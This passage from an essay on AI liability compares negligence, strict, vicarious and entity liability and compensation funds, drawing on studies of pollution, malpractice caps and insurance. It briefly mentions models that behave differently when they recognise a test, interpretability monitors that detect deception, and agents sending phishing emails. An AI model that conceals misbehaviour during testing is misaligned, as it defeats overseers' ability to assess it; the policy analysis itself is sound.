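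His own example is a developer choosing whether to publish a model's weights or serve the model through an API. Publishing makes misuse more likely but leaves fewer logs, so the victims of a cyberattack may be unable to show which model the attacker used. Suppose a hosted model would cause $10 million of harm, of which victims could trace 80% to the model, and a published one would cause $30 million, of which they could trace 10%. Under strict liability, the developer would owe $8 million if it hosted the model and $3 million if it published the weights. Under negligence, it would owe nothing if it hosted the model carefully, and $3 million if it published the weights and a court found that careless.

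So a negligence rule gives the developer some incentive to choose the safer release, but not a very strong one. A victim who can't identify the model loses a negligence claim too, so the careless developer expects to pay for only a tenth of the harm. If publishing the weights were worth more than $3 million to the company, it would publish them anyway. The incentive disappears if courts consider publication reasonable.

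### When ignorance is no excuse

Negligence law doesn't necessarily excuse a company that chose not to look for risks. The court's test in *Lance v. Wyeth* covered dangers the drug company should have known about as well as those it knew about. A developer can also use its diligence as a defence. In its answer to the Raine complaint, which Ramakrishnan quotes, OpenAI relies on thorough testing before and after release, including tests related to users' mental health. *Catastrophic Liability* cites research with judges, lawyers and insurers in which Decker and Rauhut found that good records of risk management can substantially reduce a nuclear operator's exposure to liability. This suggests that documentation can help a defendant, although nuclear operators must satisfy inspectors and can't easily choose to keep no records.

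Lawsuits can also uncover information that a company would have kept to itself. Jacob and Shapira (2022), in *An Information-Production Theory of Liability Rules*, argue that this is an advantage of negligence. A fault trial has to examine how the defendant behaved, and third parties who learn of the findings may take their business elsewhere. Negligence can therefore lower risky firms' activity levels by reducing demand, an effect missing from Shavell's comparison of negligence and strict liability. Lando, in *Two Advantages of the Negligence Rule*, observes that under strict liability victims have little reason to bring forward information about the injurer's conduct. Hemel (2016), in *Tort Law as a Public Good*, adds that a trial rewards the parties for working out which precautions would have been worthwhile, knowledge that other firms can use.

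Ramakrishnan cites research on car recalls that found plaintiffs' lawyers played a direct role in investigations. But he doesn't think courts should make victims prove specific failings for the public's benefit when a model has plainly malfunctioned. It seems morally objectionable to him to make someone with a good claim bear extra cost and uncertainty for other people's sake, and he doubts it would produce much more information. The families suing OpenAI already have reason to look for evidence of misconduct, because it can increase their damages.

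The argument from trials and the argument from strategic ignorance mostly concern different kinds of information. A company that decides to cut a testing schedule leaves a record in emails and calendars whether or not it wants to, and a trial can reveal that record. But an interpretability study exists only if someone commissions it, and the prospect of a trial is one reason not to. Jacob and Shapira's mechanism also works only if the public hears what the lawsuit revealed. A confidential settlement may prevent that, and they use their theory to reconsider whether the law should allow such secrecy.

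### How the five designs treat knowledge

Under negligence, a developer's incentive to investigate risks depends mainly on whether courts treat a failure to investigate as careless and whether victims can show that the failure contributed to their harm. Under strict developer liability, victims don't have to prove carelessness, but evidence about what caused the harm becomes more damaging to the developer. Strict liability works best for harms that victims can trace without the developer's help.

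Vicarious liability is similar for ordinary damages, because the developer pays for the agent's wrong whatever the developer knew. Interpretability could still hurt the developer's defence against a fraud claim, because fraud requires intent and a study that found a representation of deception in the model's internal activity might provide proof of it. The effect is probably small where courts would infer intent anyway from conduct such as sending thousands of fake bank emails.

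Entity liability, which holds the AI system itself liable, gives the developer the weakest reason to investigate risks if victims can collect only from the system's own capital. Novelli's version keeps people liable for their own clear mistakes. This would give a developer a particular reason to avoid interpretability research, since explaining a failure could shift liability for it from the system to the developer.

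If a compensation fund replaces lawsuits, developers no longer have to fear that victims will use a test report in court. With a flat levy, however, a developer also gains nothing by acting on the report. Experience rating, which adjusts each developer's levy to its record, would correct this. But if the rating relied on measured risk, it might make developers afraid to test again, because a bad result would immediately raise their payments. The fund could avoid this by charging untested models as if they were dangerous.

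### When interpretability becomes part of due care

Interpretability tools are already useful enough to raise these questions in practice. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey writes for Anthropic's interpretability team that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, but translating internal activity into text is proving more manageable. Anthropic runs monitors based on such tools on its models in production, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

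Due care can require a precaution that isn't a primary defence. In the earlier monitoring example, log review left $6 million of expected harm. If a monitor of internal activity cost $2 million a year and prevented a quarter of that harm, it would save $1.5 million, so omitting it would not be negligent under the Hand formula. If it prevented half, it would save $3 million, and omitting it would be negligent, even though half the harm would remain. False alarms would count as part of its cost.

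A court could reach that conclusion before most developers had adopted the tools. *Catastrophic Liability* describes a 1932 case in which a court found that a tugboat's owner had breached its duty of care because the boat had no working radio receiver, even though tugboats commonly lacked one. The receiver was cheap compared with the cargo it could have saved. A tugboat owner could buy a radio, but a developer may have to adapt an interpretability tool to its own model, and a deployer without access to the model's internal activity can't use one at all. Courts might therefore expect such monitoring first from large developers that already have the staff and the tools.

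The first developer to monitor its systems takes a legal risk, because every alert it ignores could become evidence of recklessness. Its monitor also shows that monitoring is feasible, which helps people suing its competitors. Yao's view that interpretability is too immature to serve as evidence offers only limited reassurance. A judge might refuse to let an expert use a tool's output to prove why the model deceived someone, yet admit an engineer's email about that output to prove that managers had received a warning. A tool can therefore make a company appear to have known about a risk before the tool is reliable enough to help the company explain what happened.

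Due care also cannot require the impossible. Wagner distinguishes uncertainty that research could resolve at reasonable cost from uncertainty that no feasible experiment could resolve, and criticises courts for leaving victims to bear both. She quotes a calculation that a scientist would need six million rodents to show with 95% confidence that a chemical causes cancer in fewer than one animal in a million. AI developers are better placed because they can run a model a million times. But more runs may not settle the question if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test, which makes interpretability research more valuable. A court could fairly blame a developer for not running an available test, but hardly for failing to explain a model completely, which researchers still find very difficult.

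### Remedies

Some proposals would make ignorance more expensive. *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (Wagner, 2022) argues that liability rules should require companies to rigorously investigate what they have deliberately avoided learning. It builds on a "knowledge remedy" proposed by Alexandra Lahav. Ramakrishnan's extra damages for developers that fail to investigate would work similarly. In the tracing example, testing would become cheaper than not testing only if courts almost tripled the damages against a strictly liable developer that hadn't tested.

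Such a penalty still applies only to harms that victims can trace, and it gives developers a reason to run some test, though not necessarily a thorough one. A company could commission a cheap study that was unlikely to find anything and present it as proof of diligence. Courts would then have to judge the quality of the research, which is harder than checking whether it was done.

Compulsory outside audits would take the decision to investigate away from the developer. Ramakrishnan prefers this approach because he thinks no change in liability rules would fully remove the incentive to avoid evidence. Polinsky and Shavell accept that mandatory disclosure would not harm research if the government could perfectly control how much firms investigate, but they point out that actual rules fall far short of such control. American bicycle makers must test their brakes for a 150-pound rider but not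 for a heavier one, and they don't have to test how long the cables last. An AI audit rule could likewise require tests for familiar dangers but not the open-ended interpretability work that might reveal a new one.

Audits could also give a developer some protection from liability. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that when courts make errors and innovation has large social benefits, it may be worthwhile to gather information about risks beforehand and base safety standards on it. Compliance would then reduce a firm's liability or sometimes replace it. This would address Wagner's complaint that careful testing brings no reliable immunity. But full immunity would give the developer no legal reason to look for dangers beyond the standard, so reduced damages seem better suited to a technology whose risks are still poorly understood.

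Unlike penalties, state privileges for environmental audits make knowledge less dangerous to the firm that acquires it. Many legislatures accepted the argument for this protection, but that doesn't show that companies audited more or polluted less because of it. The comparison with AI is also imperfect, because an environmental audit usually checks a plant against existing rules. An inspector might find the same violation later, so a polluter is only somewhat safer by staying ignorant. Wagner (2004) argues that even environmental laws fail to make firms assess the harm they may cause, and that firms can face more regulation when they do.

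For a developer without a comparable inspector, a privilege might not be enough. If courts excluded the test report in the tracing example, victims could trace only 20% of the harm whether or not the developer had tested. Testing would then cost the developer $1.7 million in total, down from $2.3 million, but the developer would still save $0.9 million by not testing, which would cost only $0.8 million. Testing would become worthwhile if damages for harm caused by untested agents were also raised to a little more than twice the usual amount.

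Protected incident reporting also lets other developers learn from one company's failure. The protection could cover the report and the researchers' conclusions while leaving usage logs available to victims. Under strict or vicarious liability, this would weaken the phishing victims' case only slightly, since the logs would show which agent sent the emails. Under negligence it would weaken their case more, because the researchers' conclusions might be their best evidence of what the developer knew.

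## Statistical studies of firms whose liability was limited or extended

The economic models predict that a firm will take less care if its accidents can harm others far more than they harm the firm. Comparing firms is a poor way to test this, because firms with little to lose also differ from others in many other ways. A thinly funded subsidiary may pollute because its parent company isn't liable for its debts, or because its factory is old. Natural experiments avoid much of this problem.

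In a hypothetical example, pollution falls by 5% at plants unaffected by a new law and rises by 2% at plants the law affects. If both groups would otherwise have followed the same path, the law accounts for the gap of seven percentage points. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It removes the effect of permanent differences between the groups and of any trend they share, but it fails if something else happened to only one group at about the same time as the law.

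### A ruling that protected parent companies

In *The Limits of Limited Liability*, Akey and Appel (2020) applied the method to Superfund, a 1980 federal law that makes the owners and operators of toxic sites pay to clean them up. The average cleanup costs $43 million. Lower courts disagreed about when a parent company had to pay for a subsidiary that couldn't. Appeals courts in four of eleven judicial regions held the parent liable if it controlled the subsidiary, and those in three others held it liable if it had the power to control the subsidiary. In the remaining four regions, the parent paid only if a court pierced the corporate veil under ordinary company law.

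In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court rejected the broader tests of parent company liability. After the ruling, a parent owed cleanup costs only if a court pierced the corporate veil or the parent had itself operated the polluting facility. This gave parents new protection for plants in seven regions and changed little in the other four.

Akey and Appel followed both groups from 1994 to 2003 using a federal database in which plants report the pounds of each chemical they release. The sample covered 6,953 parent companies averaging 2.8 plants each, split about evenly between the two groups of regions. The main analysis compared plants that had the same parent and plants that released the same chemical, so a parent's financial troubles or a nationwide change in a chemical's use could not easily explain the results.

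In the five years after the ruling, releases into the ground rose by 5–9% at the affected plants relative to the others. Releases of chemicals known to harm people rose about as much as other releases. Plants could have polluted more by producing more or by taking less care, and the evidence favours less care. Akey and Appel found no measurable change in output and little sign of a change in employment, but the affected plants became 15–17% less likely to reduce pollution by changing the production process, for example by modifying equipment.

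Improvements to operating practices, such as record keeping and maintenance schedules, showed no such decline. These practices are the closest thing in the data to monitoring. A developer with similar protection might keep its log reviewers but spend less on building new safeguards. But the comparison is loose, because the database records whether a plant improved its routines, not how diligently its staff followed them.

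A parent company's protection from liability matters only when its subsidiary can't pay, so the judgment-proof model predicts the largest effect among weak subsidiaries. When Akey and Appel divided the plants by credit score, the increase in pollution came from the lower half. The effect was also larger when the parent was close to financial distress, which fits the earlier argument that companies in trouble take more risks at other people's expense. Akey and Appel advise caution about these comparisons because the affected and unaffected plants within each subgroup differed in other ways.

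The subsidiaries became financially weaker. The share at high risk of paying their bills late rose by about one percentage point, compared with an average of 4.3%. Parent companies may have left less money in them once they no longer had to cover the shortfall. A developer that decides how much capital its AI system holds would likewise be tempted to keep that amount low.

### How well the result holds up

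The most convincing check concerns plants with no parent company, which gained nothing from *Bestfoods*. Their releases did not measurably change, whereas they should have risen too if a local recession or a change in public attitudes had caused the increase. Pollution in the two groups of regions had also followed similar trends before 1998. The result held when Akey and Appel left out each region in turn, when they used only states along the border between the two groups, and when they allowed for the possibility that parents had moved polluting work between plants. Releases into air and water, which Superfund cases seldom concern, showed no clear change.

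The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. About 85% of the records show no ground pollution, so the average combines plants that began polluting with plants that polluted more. The evidence is stronger for the plants that polluted more. The chance that a plant released any of a given chemical into the ground rose by about 0.8 percentage points, but this estimate was no longer statistically significant after an adjustment for trends within industries. The study measures pounds of chemicals, not illnesses, and Akey and Appel acknowledge that it can't establish whether the ruling made society worse off overall.

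### Why this resembles making an AI system the defendant

Under entity liability, a developer would be in much the same position as a parent company after *Bestfoods* and would usually owe nothing beyond the capital it had put into a separate legal person. The rise in pollution after the ruling is therefore the closest thing to a measurement of what would happen if victims could sue only the AI system.

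The 5–9% figure is still a poor forecast for AI. *Bestfoods* narrowed a liability that was already partial, and another federal law continued to regulate waste at operating plants. Many subsidiaries also own land and factories that they can lose. An AI agent with a few million dollars and no regulator might give its developer much less reason to be careful. But a developer whose customers would leave after a public failure might respond less to a change in liability than a chemical company whose waste goes unnoticed for decades.

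Before the ruling, courts in four of the seven regions asked whether the parent had actually controlled the subsidiary, for instance by taking part in its daily operations. That test gives a parent some reason to stay uninvolved. Courts in the other three asked only whether the parent could have exercised control, which is close to the rule that Mendelson proposed. Under that test, a parent gains nothing by staying uninvolved. Pollution rose by similar amounts in both sets of regions after the ruling, but Akey and Appel didn't measure how closely parents supervised their subsidiaries.

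Under *Bestfoods*, a parent company could also be liable if it ran the facility directly, but was protected if it only appointed managers, approved budgets and monitored performance. An AI law based on the same rule might protect a developer that received monthly summaries of its agent's work but not one that stepped in to control what the agent did. That would discourage some of the most useful oversight.

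Juyoung Lee and Pratima Bansal studied the 67 largest American chemical groups. Each additional layer of corporate hierarchy was associated with 39% higher toxic emissions, according to a 2024 summary by the Strategic Management Society. This finding does not come from a natural experiment, and much of the association may reflect where groups put their dirtiest sites. Parents based in states with strict environmental rules tended to place polluting sites further down the hierarchy, while those in lenient states showed almost no such pattern. The study suggests that companies use layers as a buffer, but not that a given plant becomes less careful when its owner adds one. It measured emissions and each site's position in the hierarchy, but not monitoring.

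### When stricter liability attracts firms with little to lose

If weaker liability leads to more pollution, stricter liability might reduce it. Akey and Appel cite a 2002 study by Alberini and Austin in which strict liability was associated with fewer environmental accidents. That finding doesn't show which precautions, if any, prevented accidents. Accidents might also have been fewer because companies did less of the hazardous work or because different companies did it.

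Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) found signs that large firms respond to greater liability by leaving hazardous work to separate small companies. According to Marchand's *Does Tort Reform Matter in Environmental Outcomes?* (2016), they examined legal changes that made it easier for workers to recover damages for exposure to hazardous chemicals. They reasoned that a large firm would benefit from leaving such work to a small company once a lawsuit could threaten all of the large firm's assets. Using data from the 1950s to the 1970s, they estimated that the changes had increased the number of small companies in hazardous industries by roughly 20%.

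The study did not measure whether workers inhaled more or less of the chemicals, so it does not support claims about accidents or care. Courts were also expanding other kinds of liability at the time, which may account for some of the new companies. Even so, the result points to a weakness in strict developer liability. A rich developer might respond by licensing its riskiest agents to a start-up with few assets, and total oversight could then fall even if the developer became more careful with the systems it kept.

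### Liability with money behind it

A 2001 Texas law required oil and gas producers to secure cover for environmental damage. In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019), Boomhower used the law to measure what happens when small firms can no longer escape liability through bankruptcy. Each producer had to comply when it next renewed its annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. The state had assigned the renewal months, so firms couldn't choose their dates, and Boomhower could compare producers that already had cover with those that didn't yet need it.

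About 28% of the smallest fifth of producers left the industry in the year the requirement took effect, up from 16.5% the year before, while the rate among the largest fifth stayed at about 7%. The small producers subject to the requirement also cut their output by about 5%.

Environmental outcomes improved at the same time, as Boomhower shows in an appendix. Violations of water-protection rules fell by about a quarter. Departing firms left 65% fewer orphan wells (unplugged wells with no solvent owner) for each site they had operated. The number of blowouts (uncontrolled releases of oil or gas from a well) per active drilling rig fell by 69%. When Boomhower used Louisiana as a comparison, the drop was 51%, which suggests that part of the larger figure reflected changes outside Texas.

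Insurers provided some of the incentive. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) explains that insurers set premiums according to a driller's ability to pay for damage and its safety record, so a careless firm paid more even before it had an accident. The improvement came partly from better practices and partly because the drillers with the worst records left the market and production moved to larger firms with better records. Boomhower's figures combine these effects, and the blowout data cover the whole state, so they can't show which firms became safer.

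The fall in rule violations is the most relevant result for oversight, because a violation can reveal poor care before anyone is hurt. But it doesn't show whether drillers inspected their wells more often. A similar requirement for AI developers would probably drive out some small firms too, but insurers might find it harder to judge those that remained. An insurer can examine a driller's history of violations and spills, whereas a developer releasing a new kind of agent may have almost no history to examine.

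The requirement did not eliminate orphan wells either. Oil & Gas Watch's *Texas's orphaned well count continues to grow, contaminating land and water* reports more than 12,000 in April 2026, 37% more than a year earlier. This may be partly because firms can sell a liability along with the asset that causes it. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, by Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, studied wells in four states and found that low-revenue wells were especially likely to be transferred, often to firms with less revenue.

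The NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026), a digest of the same research, reports that non-producing wells were five percentage points less likely to have been plugged five years after a transfer than wells that had stayed with their owner. Wells that went to small firms were the least likely to have been plugged. Overall output was similar after a transfer, so the buyers did not generally seem to be better at running the wells. Some sales are not attempts to avoid liability, because a small firm with low costs can keep a poor well profitable for longer. An AI developer could similarly sell an ageing model that thousands of customers still used to a company that could not afford to monitor it or pay for the harm it caused. Keeping the original developer liable after the sale would remove much of the reason for such a sale.

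### Caps on malpractice damages

Unlike Superfund liability for pollution, medical malpractice liability depends on fault, so it is a better test of the negligence rule that AI developers face today. Many American states have capped noneconomic damages, the part of an award that compensates for pain and similar losses. These caps reduce the damages for a careless mistake without changing the standard of care.

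*The deterrent effect of tort law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) found that preventable injuries in hospitals became more common after states adopted caps on malpractice damages. An earlier version, which Nora Freeman Engstrom reviewed in the legal journal Jotwell in 2015, compared five states that introduced caps between 2003 and 2005 with 26 that did not. Many types of preventable injury rose by 10–15% in the five states, but deaths did not measurably increase.

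Engstrom finds the result somewhat surprising because malpractice law puts so little pressure on doctors. Only about 2% of negligently injured patients sue, insurers pay nearly all the cost, and doctors' premiums usually don't depend on their own records. If caps still reduced safety, liability may influence organisations more than the incentives of any one employee would suggest. But the injury counts come from billing records, which miss many errors, and some other change in the five states' health care might have caused the increase in injuries.

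Of the studies in this section, this one is the most relevant to monitoring. Patient safety declined gradually, with increases both in errors that often lead to lawsuits, such as leaving an object inside a patient, and in infections that seldom do. Black says in an interview with Relias Media, a health care publisher, that people are less careful when they are less liable. The researchers attribute the pattern to a slow relaxation of care or a failure to reinforce standards. A developer's review of its logs could decline in the same way, without anyone deciding to abandon it. However, the researchers observed only the injuries and inferred the lapses behind them. Black also suggests that doctors may have become more willing to attempt risky procedures, which would be a change in activity rather than in care.

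Other research gives less support to the idea that liability makes patients safer. Courtemanche and Garuccio (2026), in *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?*, reviewed more than 100 findings and concluded that caps on noneconomic damages generally don't worsen patients' outcomes. A hospital association funded the review, though it includes the studies that found the opposite. The studies disagree less than they seem to, because several that found no effect measured deaths, and Zabinski and Black found no increase in deaths either. Studies that measure only deaths can easily miss a decline in everyday care.

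Liability can also lead doctors to take precautions that protect themselves more than their patients. Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, studied the American military health system, where some patients can't sue over their treatment. Immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on hospital stays by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. The estimate is only suggestive, but it fits the earlier concern that liability may lead developers to make their models refuse too often.

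### Who pays when several parties are at fault

When an AI agent injures someone, the developer and the deployer may both be to blame. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the full damages from either of them. Many states have replaced or limited this rule so that each defendant owes only a share based on its own fault. This makes it harder for victims to recover in full, especially if one defendant is insolvent, and might reduce care.

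Reforms that limited each defendant's damages to its share of the fault appear to have improved medical care. Among the results on the quality of childbirth care that Courtemanche and Garuccio collected, six showed improvement after such reforms, three showed no effect and none showed harm. Marchand describes a study of accidental deaths in emergency rooms by Carvell, Currie and MacLeod (2012), which also found fewer deaths. Carvell, Currie and MacLeod suggest that under the old rule victims sued the richest defendant, usually a hospital, which had little reason to add a doctor who couldn't pay much to the lawsuit. After the reforms, the hospital could reduce the damages it owed by naming the doctor, so doctors had more to lose from a mistake.

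Marchand then tested how the same reforms affected pollution, comparing states with one another and over time. Releases of hazardous chemicals fell where states had limited joint and several liability, but rose where they had capped punitive damages. This is a graduate essay, and states that change their tort law may differ from others in ways it doesn't account for. The result on punitive damages still fits the models, since a cap limits the damages a firm can be made to pay for reckless behaviour.

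These findings complicate the case for making the developer pay for everything, since some precautions, such as checking what an agent is about to send to the public, may be possible only for the deployer. But a developer and a deployer may each blame the other for a mistake that neither can explain, whereas a hospital and a doctor can usually work out who was at fault.

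## How compensation funds and no-fault schemes changed accident rates

A compensation fund pays victims whether the developer or the deployer was at fault, so victims don't have to argue over which it was. But if the fund is financed by a flat levy, developers have little reason to oversee their systems. Suppose that ten developers of equal size each sell an agent like the one in the monitoring example, that a fund has replaced lawsuits, and that each developer pays a tenth of the fund's costs. A developer that adopted both log review and the audit would reduce the expected harm from its agent from $10 million a year to $3 million. The two measures would cost it $3 million, but its share of the saving would be only $0.7 million. Log review alone would cost $1 million and save it $0.4 million. Both options cost the developer more than they save it, so it doesn't monitor.

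If all ten developers make the same calculation, each pays the fund $10 million a year. If all ten adopted both measures, each would spend only $6 million, including the levy. But any one of them could then cut its costs to $3.7 million by stopping, so an agreement to monitor would hold only if the developers could check on one another.

### Returning the cost to the careless firm

Experience rating lets the developer keep more of the saving. So does a deductible, which makes the developer pay the first part of each loss. A fund can also have a right of recovery, which lets it sue a careless developer after promptly paying the victim. The table shows what one developer expects to pay, in millions of dollars, for monitoring and for harm from its own agent. It leaves out the developer's share of the cost of other firms' accidents, which its monitoring doesn't change.

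| Monitoring | Flat levy | Levy half tied to own risk | Levy fully tied to own risk | Flat levy, fund recovers from careless firms half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 5.5 | 10.0 | 5.5 |
| Log review | 1.6 | 4.3 | 7.0 | 4.3 |
| Log review and audit | 3.3 | 4.65 | 6.0 | 3.3 |

If the fund ties half the levy to the developer's own risk, the developer has enough incentive to review logs but not to pay for the audit. The fund would have to tie about 63% of the levy to that risk before the developer would pay for the audit. Likewise, a deductible would have to be about $63 million on a $100 million loss, which a developer with $40 million couldn't pay.

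In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) responds to Abraham and Schwarcz's objection that a deductible is just the absence of insurance. He argues that even a small deductible can change behaviour out of proportion to its size. But his evidence comes from a health insurance experiment, and a company deciding whether to buy a $2 million audit probably calculates more carefully than a patient deciding whether to see a doctor.

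The right of recovery works differently because it exempts careful firms. If courts count the audit as due care, a developer owes only its share of the levy once it adopts both measures, and it will adopt them if the fund wins about a third of its claims against careless developers. The fund would again face the difficulty of proving negligence, but with thousands of claims on file, it might notice a pattern that no single phishing victim could see.

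### Michigan's fuel tanks

The most direct evidence on flat levies comes from petrol stations, whose buried steel tanks corrode and leak fuel into groundwater. Federal rules issued in 1988 required tank owners to show that they could pay for leaks, through private insurance with at least $1 million of cover or a state fund. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2009) studied Michigan, Illinois and Indiana, three neighbouring states that set up almost identical funds. Such funds got most of their money from a tax on motor fuel. Owners typically paid only about $100 a year for each tank, and an old steel tank cost no more to cover than a new one with double walls.

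The Michigan and Illinois funds were insolvent by the mid-1990s. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund, while Michigan closed its fund to new claims, so tank owners there had to buy private insurance from July 1995. One large insurer's 2004 prices ranged from $185 a year for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled tank at least 35 years old. The insurer took 10% off for an advanced leak detector and added 10–20% after a leak.

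Yin and colleagues used state records on about 236,000 tanks to compare the years before and after the change. Annual leaks per 100 sites fell from 6.51 to 2.56 in Michigan and from 5.23 to 2.82 in Illinois. Michigan's drop was larger by about 1.5 leaks, or 23% of its original rate. That difference meant about 400 fewer leaks a year, or 3,200 over eight years, and saved roughly $400 million in cleanup costs. Michigan's improvement relative to Indiana was even larger.

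Stations closed at almost the same pace in Michigan and Illinois, so closures alone can't explain the difference. About half of the difference came from stations that stayed open throughout. In Michigan, these stations reduced their average number of tanks from 3.6 to 3.1 and removed a disproportionate share of the oldest ones, while the average in Illinois stayed at 2.9. The other half came from the stations that closed, which had leaked more in Michigan than in Illinois.

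One weakness of the comparison is that Michigan began with more leaks than Illinois, and its surviving stations had nearly twice as many tanks over 20 years old. Federal standards required owners in every state to upgrade or close substandard tanks by the end of 1998, so Michigan had more room to improve whatever its insurance rules. Yin and colleagues reply that actuaries had predicted more than 3,000 further claims in Michigan between March 1995 and December 1998, which implied a higher rate of leaks than occurred. They acknowledge that the change in Michigan's insurance rules was not random and call for studies of the nine states that later closed their funds.

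Private insurance also gives owners a reason to conceal leaks, since a leak raises the premium. Yin and colleagues doubt that concealment explains the result, because state inspectors visited every two or three years, buyers usually tested the soil before purchasing a site, and an owner who failed to report a suspected leak risked a fine of $11,000 a day. They knew of only two concealed leaks during the period. An AI developer could hide a failure more easily, because the failure would not leave lasting physical evidence like contaminated soil.

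The study is more informative about equipment than about monitoring. Yin and colleagues had no maintenance logs, so they couldn't tell whether Michigan's owners inspected their tanks more often. They could observe the removal of old tanks, which is closer to a developer withdrawing an unsafe model than to one reading its logs more carefully.

The funds also made little use of their powers. William Foskett, a federal official, told the researchers that administrators who could refuse claims from owners with substandard tanks often didn't. Owners and legislators regarded payment as an entitlement, and refusing it would have delayed the cleanup. He said, "Assured financing for cleanups is a higher goal than bringing non-compliers to justice." A right of recovery avoids part of this conflict because the fund sues only after it has paid the victim. The fund would still need managers willing to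 sue the companies that finance it.

### Workers' compensation

Michigan's tank owners could prevent most leaks themselves, but workplace accidents depend on both the employer and the worker. No-fault compensation changes the incentives of both. Between 1911 and 1921, 43 American states adopted workers' compensation. Until then, injured workers had to show that their employer was negligent, and could lose the case if they had been careless too. Under the new laws, employers or their insurers paid for almost every injury at work, regardless of fault.

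Workers' compensation made accidents more expensive for employers. Fishback and Kantor (2000), in *The Economic Impact of the Switch to Workers' Compensation*, estimate that the family of a worker killed on the job could previously expect about half a year's earnings on average. Under the new laws, most states provided between two and eight years' earnings. Insurers also based premiums partly on each employer's accident record, which gave firms a much stronger incentive to prevent accidents than a flat levy would have.

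Deaths nevertheless rose in coal mining. Fishback and Kantor report that Fishback's 1987 study of 23 coal states from 1903 to 1930 associated the new laws with a 28% higher death rate. Buffum put the increase at 19%, using a slightly different sample. But in manufacturing, Chelius found that deaths from machinery declined. Buffum reanalysed those data and, in some versions of the analysis, found smaller declines that may have been due to chance.

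Fishback and Kantor explain the contrast between mines and factories by who could prevent each kind of accident cheaply. Mining companies paid miners by the ton, so a miner could earn more by finishing a load before propping up the roof. Under negligence law, he would probably get little or nothing if the roof fell, because he had been careless. Workers' compensation paid him anyway. The company had a financial reason to stop him, but a foreman might need a whole day to visit sixty men scattered through the mine, and the roof's condition kept changing. Insurers offered safer mines lower premiums, and companies responded with first-aid teams and safety training, but hiring enough supervisors apparently cost more than paying the extra claims. In a factory, a foreman could see sixty workers in about two hours, and the company could put guards over blades and gears.

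Better reporting may account for some of the increase in coal deaths. Fishback also found a 20% higher death rate in states that had kept negligence liability but weakened employers' defences, so the increase isn't evidence against no-fault schemes in particular. Both legal changes moved part of the cost of accidents from miners, who could prevent roof falls with little effort, to companies that couldn't.

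Later evidence is more favourable to workers' compensation. *Promoting Safety Through Workers' Compensation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1989) used 1982 data to estimate that fatality rates would be more than 20% higher without workers' compensation. Viscusi and Moore infer that the incentive from higher premiums outweighed any moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. They projected the figure from differences in benefits and did not observe a state abolishing the scheme. Fishback and Kantor add that most modern studies associate more generous benefits with more nonfatal injuries, though some of those may be extra claims rather than extra accidents.

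In the model in *Workers' Compensation Insurance, Experience-Rating, and Occupational Injuries*, raising benefits increases injuries less at firms whose premiums follow their own claims record more closely (experience rating). These firms tend to be larger.

A developer that hosts its own model is much like the factory owner, because it can watch many agents from one place and add safeguards that apply to all of them. A developer that has published its model's weights is more like the mine owner, because it can't see what distant copies are doing. Users are the people most likely to behave like the miners. A user who knows that a fund will pay for an agent's mistakes may stop checking its work, so a fund that charged only developers could weaken a precaution that only users can take.

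### No-fault car insurance

Workers' compensation made employers pay more often. No-fault car insurance, which sixteen states adopted in the 1970s, reduced the liability of the person who caused the accident, which is closer to what AI developers might want. Drivers' own insurers paid for their injuries, and the law blocked lawsuits against the careless driver unless the harm passed a threshold.

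Most of these states made insurance compulsory at the same time, which could itself have changed how people drove. To separate the two effects, *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Dehejia, 2003) compared no-fault states with states that had compulsory insurance but still allowed ordinary lawsuits. Using data from 1970 to 1998, it estimated that limiting lawsuits raised traffic deaths by about 6%. The estimate was smaller and no longer statistically significant when the analysis covered only the four-year window around each change in the law.

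Cummins, Phillips and Weiss (2001), in *The Incentive Effects of No Fault Automobile Insurance*, also found higher rates of fatal accidents under no-fault laws, using data from 1982 to 1994. In 1982 Landes had reported an increase too, but Zador and Lund couldn't confirm it with more years of data. Gallo (1984), in *Assessment of the Effect of No-Fault Insurance*, compared the 16 no-fault states with the other 34 before and after the change and found that fatal accidents differed by only 0.7%. But his test could detect only effects larger than about 7%, so it can't rule out the 6% that Cohen and Dehejia later estimated. Trout considers the literature as a whole inconclusive.

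Limiting lawsuits might affect AI developers more than drivers, even if its true effect on driving is small. Drivers have a strong reason to be careful under any law because they can die in a crash. A developer whose agent defrauds strangers faces no physical danger and may never hear from the victims. Most drivers also had liability insurance already, so limiting lawsuits changed less for them than it would for an uninsured company.

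Cohen and Dehejia also found that insurance could make driving more dangerous. They used the compulsory insurance laws to isolate drivers who bought cover only because they had to, and estimated that each percentage-point fall in the share of uninsured drivers raised deaths by about 2%. This seems to conflict with Michigan's experience, but a car insurer usually couldn't see how a customer drove, whereas a tank insurer could find out a tank's age and material. A study by Jin and Vasserman that Trout cites supports this explanation. Drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount were already safer than average, and then became 30% safer.

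### Whether insurers could price AI risk

Trout applies this distinction to frontier AI. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which may have a commercial interest in his conclusions, though he says it did not fund the research. He argues that insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh the carelessness that coverage encourages. He expects this to happen most often when the customers are large businesses, the insurer is a specialist, the possible losses are too large for the insurer to wait for claims data, and the law makes clear who must pay.

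Frontier AI meets some of these conditions. It has few developers, so an insurer could examine each one closely. Trout reports from conversations with people in the industry that insurers give disproportionate attention to policies above roughly $100 million. Having few firms also makes even a flat levy less harmful to incentives. If three equal developers shared the fund's costs instead of ten, each would bear a third of the harm it caused, which in the monitoring example is enough to justify log review but not the audit.

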